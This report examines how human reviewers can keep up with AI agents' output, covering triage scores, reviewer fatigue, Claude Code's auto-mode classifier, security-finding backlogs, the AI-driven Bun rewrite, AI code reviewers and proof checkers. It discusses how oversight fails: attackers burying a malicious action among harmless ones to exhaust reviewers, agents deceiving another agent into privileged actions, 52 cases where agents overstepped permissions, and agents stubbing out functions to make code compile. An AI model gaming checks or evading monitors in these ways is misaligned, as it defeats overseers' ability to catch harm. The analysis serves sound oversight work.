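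A low cut-off also helps attackers. Using the same assumed fatigue curve as before, Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to tire the reviewer. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time at either escalation rate.

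### What random sampling is good for

Suppose that 48 of the company's 48,000 daily requests are harmful, a rarer kind of problem than the serious errors considered earlier. The reviewers can read 1,200 requests a day. The table compares choosing those 1,200 at random with choosing them using a scorer that includes 80% of the harmful requests.

| | Random choice | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that reach a reviewer | about 1 | about 38 |
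| Harmless requests read for each harmful one | about 1,000 | about 30 |
| Harmful requests nobody sees | about 47 | about 10 |

The scorer is far better, but reviewers still read about 30 harmless requests for each harmful one, and about 10 harmful requests run unseen every day. Reviewers will also miss some of the 38 harmful requests they are shown. About 3% of the requests they read are harmful, so at the miss rates from the experiment with cluttered pictures (16% to 30%), they would catch between 27 and 32. Good triage also makes reviewers more alert, because they see harmful requests more often.

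Reviewing a random sample of requests catches little of the harm but gives a good estimate of how common it is. Over 30 days the reviewers would read 36,000 randomly chosen requests and find about 36 harmful ones. Allowing for chance, this puts the harm rate between roughly 0.07% and 0.13%. An estimate from a single day is much less precise. On 30% of days the reviewers would find no harmful requests in their sample of 1,200, and that result is still compatible with a harm rate of 0.25%, or 120 harmful requests a day. The estimate will also be 30% too low if reviewers fail to recognise 30% of the harmful requests they read.

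The company could combine the two by giving 1,100 reviews to the highest-scoring requests and 100 to a random sample of the rest. The sample would show whether the scorer works, but slowly. With about 10 harmful requests among nearly 47,000, reviewers would find one in the sample about every seven weeks. If they found five in that time, the scorer would be missing far more harmful requests than the company believed.

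Without such a sample, a scorer that learns from reviewers' decisions gets no feedback on the requests it wrongly scores low. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a theoretical paper on sending an AI's cases to busy experts, studies a system that learns only from the cases it sends to people, and only once they have finished. If such a system gives one kind of harmful request a low score, no reviewer sees those requests, so the score is never corrected.

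### Fewer questions

Batching shows a reviewer several requests at once, and it helps most when the requests are nearly identical. If forty agents each want to update the same software package, a reviewer could study one request for six minutes and spend half a minute checking how each of the others differs. That takes about 26 minutes, compared with four hours to study all forty in full. The reviewer needs a reliable way to find requests that belong together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tools for searching, clustering and summarising agent logs, and these might provide one. However, a reviewer can miss one harmful request among thirty-nine good ones, and early requests have to wait until the batch is complete.

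A plan is a batch of actions that a person judges before any of them happens. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts. This suggests that people give more thought to requests that give them something to judge. It doesn't show that they catch more danger, because they may reject plans over matters of taste.

Permission limits remove the need to ask. If a test agent works on a copy of the shop's database filled with invented customers, nobody has to approve its deletions. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes that developers declare in advance which tools and data an application's agents may use and where they must stop for a person. Separate software enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the agents' compliance. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype of selected parts of their proposal. Nobody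 has yet measured how many requests such limits would save in an ordinary company.

Strict limits take work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxes, closed environments that contain an agent's actions, as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Users tend to choose easier options. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow every command and another 43% have rules that amount to the same thing, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Even a rule that allows only Python programs, which is typical of the 43%, lets an agent delete files or send them anywhere.

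When there are many agents, limiting each one may not be enough. An agent that lacks permission to issue refunds might ask an agent that has it to issue one, and the second agent may treat the request as a legitimate instruction. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving each helper agent narrower permissions than the agent that delegated to it, and checking authority again at every privileged action.

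### Pausing agents when reviewers are full

All of these schemes can still send people more requests than they can handle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, describes capacity thresholds that slow or pause agents to prevent this. The organisation sets a separate limit for each reviewer and risk tier, and tracks how long requests have waited, how fast reviewers approve them, how long they look at each, how often they overrule the agent and how many planted errors they catch. If approvals per hour rise while the share of planted errors caught falls, the reviewers are probably rushing, even if the queue is short. To find a sustainable load, the organisation can have reviewers examine some past cases without time pressure and compare what they find with what reviewers catch at normal speed.

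A cap stops much less work when combined with triage. Suppose the thousand-agent company normally sends 2.5% of requests to people, which uses all 1,200 of its daily reviews. On a day when the share rises to 4%, 1,920 requests need a person and 720 have to wait. Only the agents that made those 720 requests stop. Without triage, the company could run only 25 agents.

The cap works only if the company keeps it fixed when work piles up. It also has to measure the amount of work in each request, because a developer limited only by the number of requests can put forty changes into one. Naito's proposal for patent offices and similar institutions deals with this by weighting each submission by features that software can count. A patent application with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty citations uses much more of the allowance than one with three claims and ten pages. Once the total reaches the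 cap, further submissions have to take another route, such as a waiting period tied to the applicant's identity.

Naito deliberately avoids judging content. If an AI judged which submissions to admit, its mistakes would affect who gets in, and if people did it, they would use up the time that the cap is meant to protect. For agents, the countable features might be changed lines, files and outside services. These help predict how long a review will take but only weakly indicate whether a request is harmful, so the company would still need tiers or scores. Under Naito's assumed growth rates, the design delays overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. That advantage disappears in most simulations if the design's effect on load fades within about six years.

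### Learning when to defer

People write the rules described so far. In learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, a system learns whether to decide a case itself or pass it to a human expert. Early systems based this choice only on whether the expert would do better on that case. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) argues that the system should also take into account whether the delay is acceptable. A request worth sending to a person when the queue is short may not be worth sending when two hundred others are waiting.

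*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) presents DeCCaF, a method that estimates how likely each expert is to make costly mistakes on each case, then assigns all the cases together within a limit on each expert's workload. This can produce different assignments from choosing the best expert for each case. Suppose a senior reviewer catches 90% of faulty tax changes and 60% of security flaws, a junior catches 80% and 30%, and each has time for one request. If the senior takes the tax change, her stronger area, the two catch an average of 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 errors when both requests are faulty. If she takes the security request instead, they catch 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4.

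DeCCaF assumes that an expert's accuracy stays the same all day. FALCON, the method in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), lets accuracy change with the number of cases the expert has already handled. Its simulated experts improve as they warm up, peak after 2.5% to 10% of the workload, and then get worse, most steeply between 25% and 50%. Turan's fatigue curve has no warm-up. If real reviewers do warm up, the riskiest request of the day should come after a few easier ones.

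Both methods have weak evidence about people. DeCCaF's tests use synthetic experts on fraud detection, and FALCON's experts follow randomly generated performance curves. Such tests can show that a method makes good use of a known workload curve, but a company would first have to measure its own reviewers' curves. Fraud is also an easier case than agent oversight, because a bank usually learns eventually whether a payment was fraudulent, while a developer who blocks a command may never find out whether it would have done harm.

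### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's auto mode applies several of these ideas at large scale. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and later reported 97%. Most of the interruptions therefore didn't change what the agent did. The high rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if only 1% were harmful.

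Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Actions allowed by the user's own narrow rules run immediately, as do file reads and searches, which can't change anything. Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can undo them later. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a classifier. The classifier first applies a quick yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions the filter flags. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

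Anthropic measured both kinds of error when it introduced the mode:

| Test | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 from Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, out of 52 real cases where an agent overstepped | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks allowed, out of 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

At the thousand-agent company, the quick filter alone would raise about 4,100 false alarms a day, more than three times as many as the reviewers can read. Both stages together would raise about 190 and catch 40 of the 48 harmful requests, and the reviewers could spend half an hour on each flagged request. These rates may not carry over to another company. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified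 the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent normally receives the reason and looks for a safer way without asking a person. The user has to step in only after repeated blocks. A false alarm therefore causes little disruption, so the classifier can be stricter than in a system that interrupts someone each time.

In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so having people this inattentive check what auto mode lets through would add almost nothing. A careful engineer might do much better, and Anthropic itself says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who really does examine every action.

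Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. In a separate test of hidden malicious instructions, none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was 0.09% even with permission checks switched off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

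BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with much worse results. The test used 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, such as vague instructions to clean up branches or cancel jobs. Auto mode allowed 81% of the actions classed as dangerous and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. An AI model, with some human checking, decided which actions were dangerous, and many of its labels are probably debatable. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 dangerous actions auto mode allowed never reached the classifier, because earlier tiers had already let them through. If the labels are right, nearly half of these misses would have happened even with a better classifier.

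Removing permission prompts can also increase the amount of code people have to review. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, the people using it ship about 25% more pull requests. Keen users may have shipped more anyway, but if auto mode caused even part of the difference, it replaced some prompts that people mostly just approve with code that someone has to read.

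### The flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found

Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the model had found 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People, mostly at six outside security firms, reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the project's maintainers. While a finding waits for review, the flaw stays open and an attacker may find it too.

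The reviewers start with the findings that the model rates as most serious, so the model's rating serves as the risk score. By May they had assessed 1,752 of the findings it had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Because there are so few false alarms, the probability that a finding is real hardly affects the ranking, which depends mainly on severity and review time.

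Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that an earlier check of 198 severity ratings didn't show how often the model wrongly flags sound code. The larger check partly answers this, since 165 of the 1,752 findings were not real, but it covers only findings near the top of the list. Nobody knows how many of the other 16,817 the model underrated. If 2% of them are serious, about 340 serious flaws are at the back of the queue. Checking a random sample of the low-rated findings would help estimate the number.

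The backlog has grown even though reviewers have worked faster. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the number of findings that outside firms had reviewed by May, and Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives the number for 2 November. The comparison is rough because the November figures include findings by other Claude models.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
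|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Share reviewed | 8% | 17% |
| Share of reviewed findings that were real | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Not reviewed by outside firms | 21,119 | 31,590 |

Coverage doubled, but the number of findings without outside review rose by half because the security firms reviewed only about three for every ten new ones. At that pace, they would need more than three years to clear the backlog even if the models found nothing else. Anthropic calls human triage the "rate limiting step". It has sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for unchecked findings. This shortens the firms' queue but leaves maintainers to sort out the false alarms.

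Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to write the fixes. By November they had patched 629 of the reported flaws. According to Anthropic, a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked the company to report flaws more slowly. They were in effect asking for a capacity cap. Hiring more people to check findings would only have lengthened the maintainers' queue.

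## Tests, proofs and AI reviewers in place of human reading

Automated review tries to settle requests without a person reading them, whereas triage decides which requests a person reads. It uses tests, fixed rules, proof checkers or other AI systems. People still have to define what counts as correct, sort out false alarms and read the requests the software can't settle. The time saved depends mostly on how hard it is to define "correct".

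### What a passing test is worth

A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For the tax bug, a test might place an order and check that the program adds tax once. The test takes seconds, and an agent whose change fails can try again before a person reviews it. If 40 of 100 changes fail, the reviewer has 60 to read. She would save far more time by merging those 60 unread, but that is only safe if she would have accepted nearly all the changes that pass.

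In a study published in March 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. The benchmark uses tests to decide whether an agent's patch (its proposed change) solves the problem. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed five AI models' 296 patches, most of which had passed the tests. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI.

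Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted 68%. METR used that figure as the baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

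Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. A company in a hurry might put up with bad style, but not broken code. Reviewers elsewhere also look for things that tests rarely cover. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites Haider and Zimmermann's analysis of 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests. People often raised documentation, code structure and security in those comments.

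The study probably understates what agents can do, because each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now about a year old. In the baseline, the maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted, which shows how noisy human approval is. The patches were also small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average. At 300 lines an hour, that takes three or four minutes to read, so a reviewer loses little time by reading them as well as running the tests.

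### Translating Bun in eleven days

When AI agents rewrote Bun, a popular toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, people could not feasibly read all the code. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that it kept having memory errors, many of which the programming language Rust prevents, so he had agents translate it into Rust from Zig, its original language. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model, so his account also advertises his employer's product.

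The translation of the Zig code passed all of Bun's tests in May 2026, 11 days after work began, and Sumner merged it. He was the only engineer supervising about 50 automated workflows, which ran up to 64 agents at once. At 400 lines an hour, the middle of the range that SmartBear recommended, reading the 535,496 lines of Zig would take about 1,340 hours. That is about 11 days of work for twenty reviewers reading six hours a day. Reviewing the translation itself would take longer, because the change added more than a million lines.

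The port of Bun had to pass Bun's existing tests before it was merged. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, containing about 1.4 million checks. Sumner reports that no tests were skipped or deleted, and he confirmed before merging that they were actually running. Two AI reviewers also compared each translated file with the original, and another agent applied their corrections.

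Sumner spent much of his time on the process. He discussed translation rules with Claude for three hours, had it write them up as a guide, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. When agents made mistakes, he changed their instructions instead of repairing the code himself. For example, when agents were told to make the code compile, they replaced some functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments explaining their workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

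He also read "a lot of the code" alongside the Zig original, but even reading twelve hours a day at 400 lines an hour, he could have covered only about a tenth of it.

### What got past the tests

Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and failed after it) and says the team has fixed them all. In one case, the Zig code updated a record inside a safety check. Rust leaves the equivalent check out of the finished product, so the update no longer happened there, although the debugging version still worked. In another, a leftover placeholder cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects needed more.

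As Liu (2026) points out in a blog post on the port, a test suite checks known behaviour on known paths. It may not check how the program handles errors, heavy loads or several things happening at once.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million new lines. He had fallen out with the Bun team, but his point is fair. Part of the answer is that a translation only has to behave like the original, and that Rust's compiler catches many of the memory errors the tests had missed. But some faults, including the 19 regressions, get past both the compiler and the tests.

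The compiler's protection also has gaps. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its rules. According to *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*, a personal blog post, someone reported the day after the merge that the code failed a check by Miri, a tool for finding operations whose results Rust doesn't define. Sumner's team now runs Miri on a growing part of the code and also uses fuzzing, in which software feeds a program generated inputs to try to make it fail. By July, the fuzzer had run Bun's parsers (the parts that read code and data files) 100 billion times and had led to about 15 pull requests, which people reviewed.

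The first stable release, *Bun 1.4* (2026), came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Shortly before that, Piirainen complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* of repeatedly missed release dates and counted more than 5,000 open pull requests. In a single month, one automated account had made 15,800 commits to the project, while Sumner had made 790. The port was not the only cause of the delay, since the release also added many features and fixed more than 2,900 issues. It is also unclear whether users suffered much. Claude Code had been running on the Rust version since June, as Willison (2026) confirmed by inspecting his own copy, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. In October, Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, announced fixes for another 166 issues, though that total includes both old and new faults.

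Few projects could use the same method. Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, stresses that it takes an extremely thorough test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code well. Bun also had a working program that showed what the new one should do in almost every situation. The online shop's old program can't show how to fix the tax bug, because its output is what needs to change.

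### What AI reviewers add

An AI reviewer reads a change and comments on it, much as a colleague would. Nobody has to specify the correct results beforehand, so a company can use one on almost any code. Newer AI reviewers are agents that can look up related files or run tools to check whether a suspected problem is real. At He and colleagues' company, AI reviewers came to check 84% of pull requests.

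Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied how AI reviewers changed the review process in 207 public GitHub projects, using data on 1.02 million reviewed pull requests between May 2022 and February 2026. They grouped the projects by how each adopted AI review, and compared the period before any AI reviewer with the period after the first agent reviewer. They measured speed as the days from opening a pull request to the decision, per thousand changed lines. For quality, they counted "review smells", warning signs such as a missing description, a change of more than 500 lines or a review that takes over two days.

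| How projects adopted AI review | Days per thousand lines, before and after | Pull requests with a warning sign, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 8.5 → 6.0 | 84% → 86% |
| Early, with simpler AI reviewers | 5.4 → 5.3 | 84% → 88% |
| Rapidly, once agents were available | 10.4 → 5.9 | 81% → 84% |

Decisions became significantly faster in the first and third groups. Warning signs became significantly more common only among the early adopters, and did not become rarer in any group.

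The gain in speed looks real, although dividing by the number of lines exaggerates it. That makes large changes look quick, and in the two faster groups agents were more often involved in reviewing large changes. But pull requests that an agent reviewed first, or that several agents reviewed, were also less likely to take more than two days, a measure that isn't adjusted for size.

The quality result is harder to interpret. While projects were using AI reviewers, 69% to 76% of pull requests reviewed only by people had a warning sign, compared with 78% to 94% of those that involved AI. Most of the difference comes from one sign, which applies when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. It almost always applies when a project uses one AI reviewer for everything. None of the signs measures how many faults reached users. Zhong and colleagues therefore provide good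 evidence that AI review can speed up decisions, but little evidence about whether it catches more or fewer errors than people do.

They also show where the time savings came from. In the faster kinds of agent review, agents did the inspection in 75% to 95% of pull requests, and a person then typically added one short comment. One such comment read, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change. A person still made the decision, but apparently relied on the agent's summary.

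False alarms use up some of the time saved. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study of 3,109 pull requests that found substantial noise in AI reviewers' feedback. If four of an AI reviewer's five comments on a change are useless and a developer needs a minute to dismiss each useless one, she spends four minutes on them, which is most of a six-minute review.

Companies disagree about how much authority an AI reviewer should have. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of merge approvals at a financial technology start-up, notes that Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but don't approve any, whereas GitHub's agents can approve pull requests. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents should take over routine approval entirely, with humans still approving high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and code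 subject to regulation.

### When two checkers miss the same error

Relying on one AI reviewer for everything is risky because nothing else may catch what it misses. Adding a second helps only as far as its mistakes differ from the first one's:

share of errors both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first let through, so 1% of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second catches nothing new and 10% get past both. The table applies this to the 480 serious errors a day at the thousand-agent company.

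| Of the errors the first misses, the second also misses | Errors that get past both | Number a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | about 5 |
| 30% | 3% | about 14 |
| 60% | 6% | about 29 |
| 100% (the same items) | 10% | 48 |

Even people rarely make errors independently of one another. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately. On a million test inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance, because different programmers made mistakes on the same hard cases. AI models share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Those were test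 questions, so the rate for code review could be quite different.

A person and an AI system can also miss the same problems. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been independent of auto mode's.

The Bun port used copies of the same model to write and review the code. Sumner gave the reviewers a separate context, without the writer's reasoning, and told them only to look for faults. This should make them less likely to defend the work, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. If the model doesn't know that a Rust check is left out of the finished program, the reviewer will miss the same mistake the writer made. Two AI reviewers read every line of the original translation, yet regressions still reached users. Without a count of the faults the reviewers caught,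 nobody can calculate their miss rate.

Running the same model a second time helps catch errors it missed by chance, but not errors it consistently misses. Combining different kinds of checks is more promising, because a test can fail on a line that every reader finds convincing. A company can plant errors to measure how often two checkers miss the same ones. If each checker misses 100 of 1,000 planted errors and their misses are independent, about 10 errors should get past both. If 60 do, the second checker is adding much less than its 90% detection rate suggests.

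### What a proof checker guarantees

In mathematics, software can check a proof completely. A person or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof, however persuasive it sounds.

Machine-checked proofs remove the most time-consuming part of the review. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research-level problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented the results as proof attempts and warned that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least a decade, with Lean proofs and a 249-page manuscript. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word that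 marks a step the author has left unproved. A mathematician who wants to know whether the formal theorems are true can run the checker instead of reading the manuscript. She should also have Lean list the axioms the proofs use, to confirm that nobody has added an unjustified one.

The checker doesn't verify that the formal theorem is the one people cared about. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A statement that contains n − 5 may therefore mean something unintended when n is less than 5, and a proof could rely on that. A theorem might also assume two conditions that no object can satisfy together. Any claim about the objects that satisfy both is then true, because there aren't any, and Lean will accept the proof.

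An expert therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. This usually takes much less time than reading the proof, and is easier still when the definitions come from a library that many mathematicians already use. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says that its model produced the mathematical arguments, that its staff helped to formalise them, and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness.

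In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 more mathematics manuscripts, many with Lean proofs. A rough guess is that an expert needs 40 hours to check a manuscript in full, but two to confirm that a formal statement means what it should. At those rates, reading all 722 would take about 28,900 hours, or 16 working years. Confirming the statements would take about 1,440 hours if every manuscript had a Lean proof, but those without one still need the full reading. A low early count of mistakes wouldn't show that the rest are sound, because the count will depend on how many experts have had time to look.

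A proof checker also spares reviewers from reading failed attempts. OpenAI claims to have spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten August results, but Willison (2026) noticed that it didn't reveal how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success. That number matters to anyone estimating how good the model is, but not to a reviewer, because software can discard a thousand failed proofs before she sees one.

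Programmers can also prove things about software, but they have to specify what the software should do. A proof that the shop never taxes an order twice would also hold for a program that never charges tax. A full specification would need to cover exports, refunds and exemptions, and somebody would have to update it whenever the law changed. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Gerwin Klein and colleagues, 2009) reports that proving about 8,700 lines of code correct took around 20 person-years. AI may greatly reduce that effort, but people will still have to agree on the specification.

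### Which work is cheap to check

Automated review is cheapest where one definition of "correct" covers many pieces of work:

time saved = requests covered × time saved on each − time to write and maintain the check − time spent on false alarms

A check that takes ten hours to write and saves five minutes per request has saved as much time as it took to write after 120 requests, ignoring false alarms. Bun's tests already existed and covered all 1,448 files. Translations, upgrades that shouldn't change behaviour and proofs of agreed theorems are good candidates for automated checks. Fixes for reproducible bugs are too, though the test for a bug shows only that this bug is gone.

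Checking still takes a lot of work when each request needs its own definition of "correct". If an agent proposes a new refund policy, no existing test can determine whether the shop should adopt it. Tests also can't settle whether code will be easy to change next year, so a reviewer may have to judge that. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that even with extensive automation, people got much of the value of review from discussing alternatives, understanding why a change was made, teaching colleagues and keeping track of how a system was evolving. An AI reviewer can explain a change, but people learn from the explanation only if they take the time to study it.

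When automated checks handle the easy requests, those left for people are harder on average. Suppose the checks reliably handle 90% of the thousand-agent company's 48,000 daily requests, and the remaining 4,800 take 12 minutes each instead of six. Reviewing them would take 960 hours a day, but the company's twenty reviewers have only 120 hours between them. To keep up, the company would have to handle 98.75% of its requests automatically, leaving 600 a day for the reviewers.

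## Human review in automated AI research

AI research is difficult to check automatically because much of it concerns open questions. Software can confirm that training code runs and check a formal proof, but no test can determine beforehand whether an idea deserves a month of work. Research at AI companies also produces the next agents, so a mistake that reviewers miss may end up in the systems they later have to supervise.

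### Five decisions in one project

Suppose a research agent proposes a stricter filter for the web pages that a company trains its language models on. With the filter, a model might learn as much from half the text. People might have to approve five things before the filter affects a product. The times below are rough guesses for a moderately sized project.

| Decision | What the reviewer has to judge | Time needed |
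|---|---|---|
| The question | Would the answer matter, and has anyone already found it? | Minutes to hours |
| The experiment | Could the result distinguish a good filter from luck? | Hours |
| The computing power | Is this worth the chips it would use? | Minutes, unless the run is very large |
| The reading of the results | Does the evidence support the agent's conclusion? | Days |
| The use of a new model trained this way | Is the model better, and is it safe enough? | Weeks, for several people |

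A request for 500 hours on one chip is the easiest to approve, because the reviewer mainly compares the hours with a budget. A research question is also quick to approve, but nobody finds out whether approving it was wise until the project is over.

Reading the results is the slowest research step. For example, a data filter may have kept pages that resemble the test questions, which would raise the score without improving the model. To notice this, the reviewer has to look at the data and know what usually goes wrong. Quick expert reviews are unreliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been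 rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

Approving a new model requires judging its danger as well as its quality. Many developers' safety policies name autonomous AI improvement as a risk, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). The evidence for an approval can look stronger than it is. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing. The conclusion may still have been right, but an approver would have had to examine the survey to discover that it added little support.

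### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Both companies published figures in September 2026 on how much of their research AI does. All of these figures are self-reported.

Anthropic measured AI's role in its research on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4 by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

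Ghaffary's headline, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, makes AL4 work sound more independent than the definition does. But "supervises" could describe both a researcher who checks every result and one who skims the agent's summary, so a rising share of work at AL4 doesn't measure how much review that work receives.

Anthropic, with about 30,000 agents at work, analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. Its automated monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. People would have needed 2.8 million hours to check a billion decisions at ten seconds each, which is a month's work for about 17,000 people. A second system flags about 100,000 session records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

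With only fifty cases a week, a small team can spend hours on each. But both systems look for dangerous behaviour, which doesn't include drawing a false conclusion from a badly designed experiment. The researcher who started the work has to catch that mistake.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 days for every day of human work, compared with less than one before June. This ratio is about half of Anthropic's six to one, though the two companies count different kinds of agent use.

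OpenAI also found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The need to intervene limits how many such tasks a researcher can run overnight. Some interventions may have taken only a few seconds, and the figure doesn't separate correcting the agent from supplying missing details. An AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. Open-ended research probably has uncertain outcomes more often than bug fixes do, so the figure may understate how much help open-ended research needs.

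Agents have also saved OpenAI's researchers some attention. They are good at troubleshooting the company's research systems, and one team stopped holding its sessions for helping colleagues with failing experiments.

People at OpenAI still set research priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of the text its agents produce is high-level planning. People may not keep this role, because AI is getting better at research choices too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

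### Agents attempt two unpublished papers

Most tests of research agents use tasks that software can score, such as making a small model train faster. To test work that software can't score, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about ways to detect new data that differ from the data a model is used to. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and more for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

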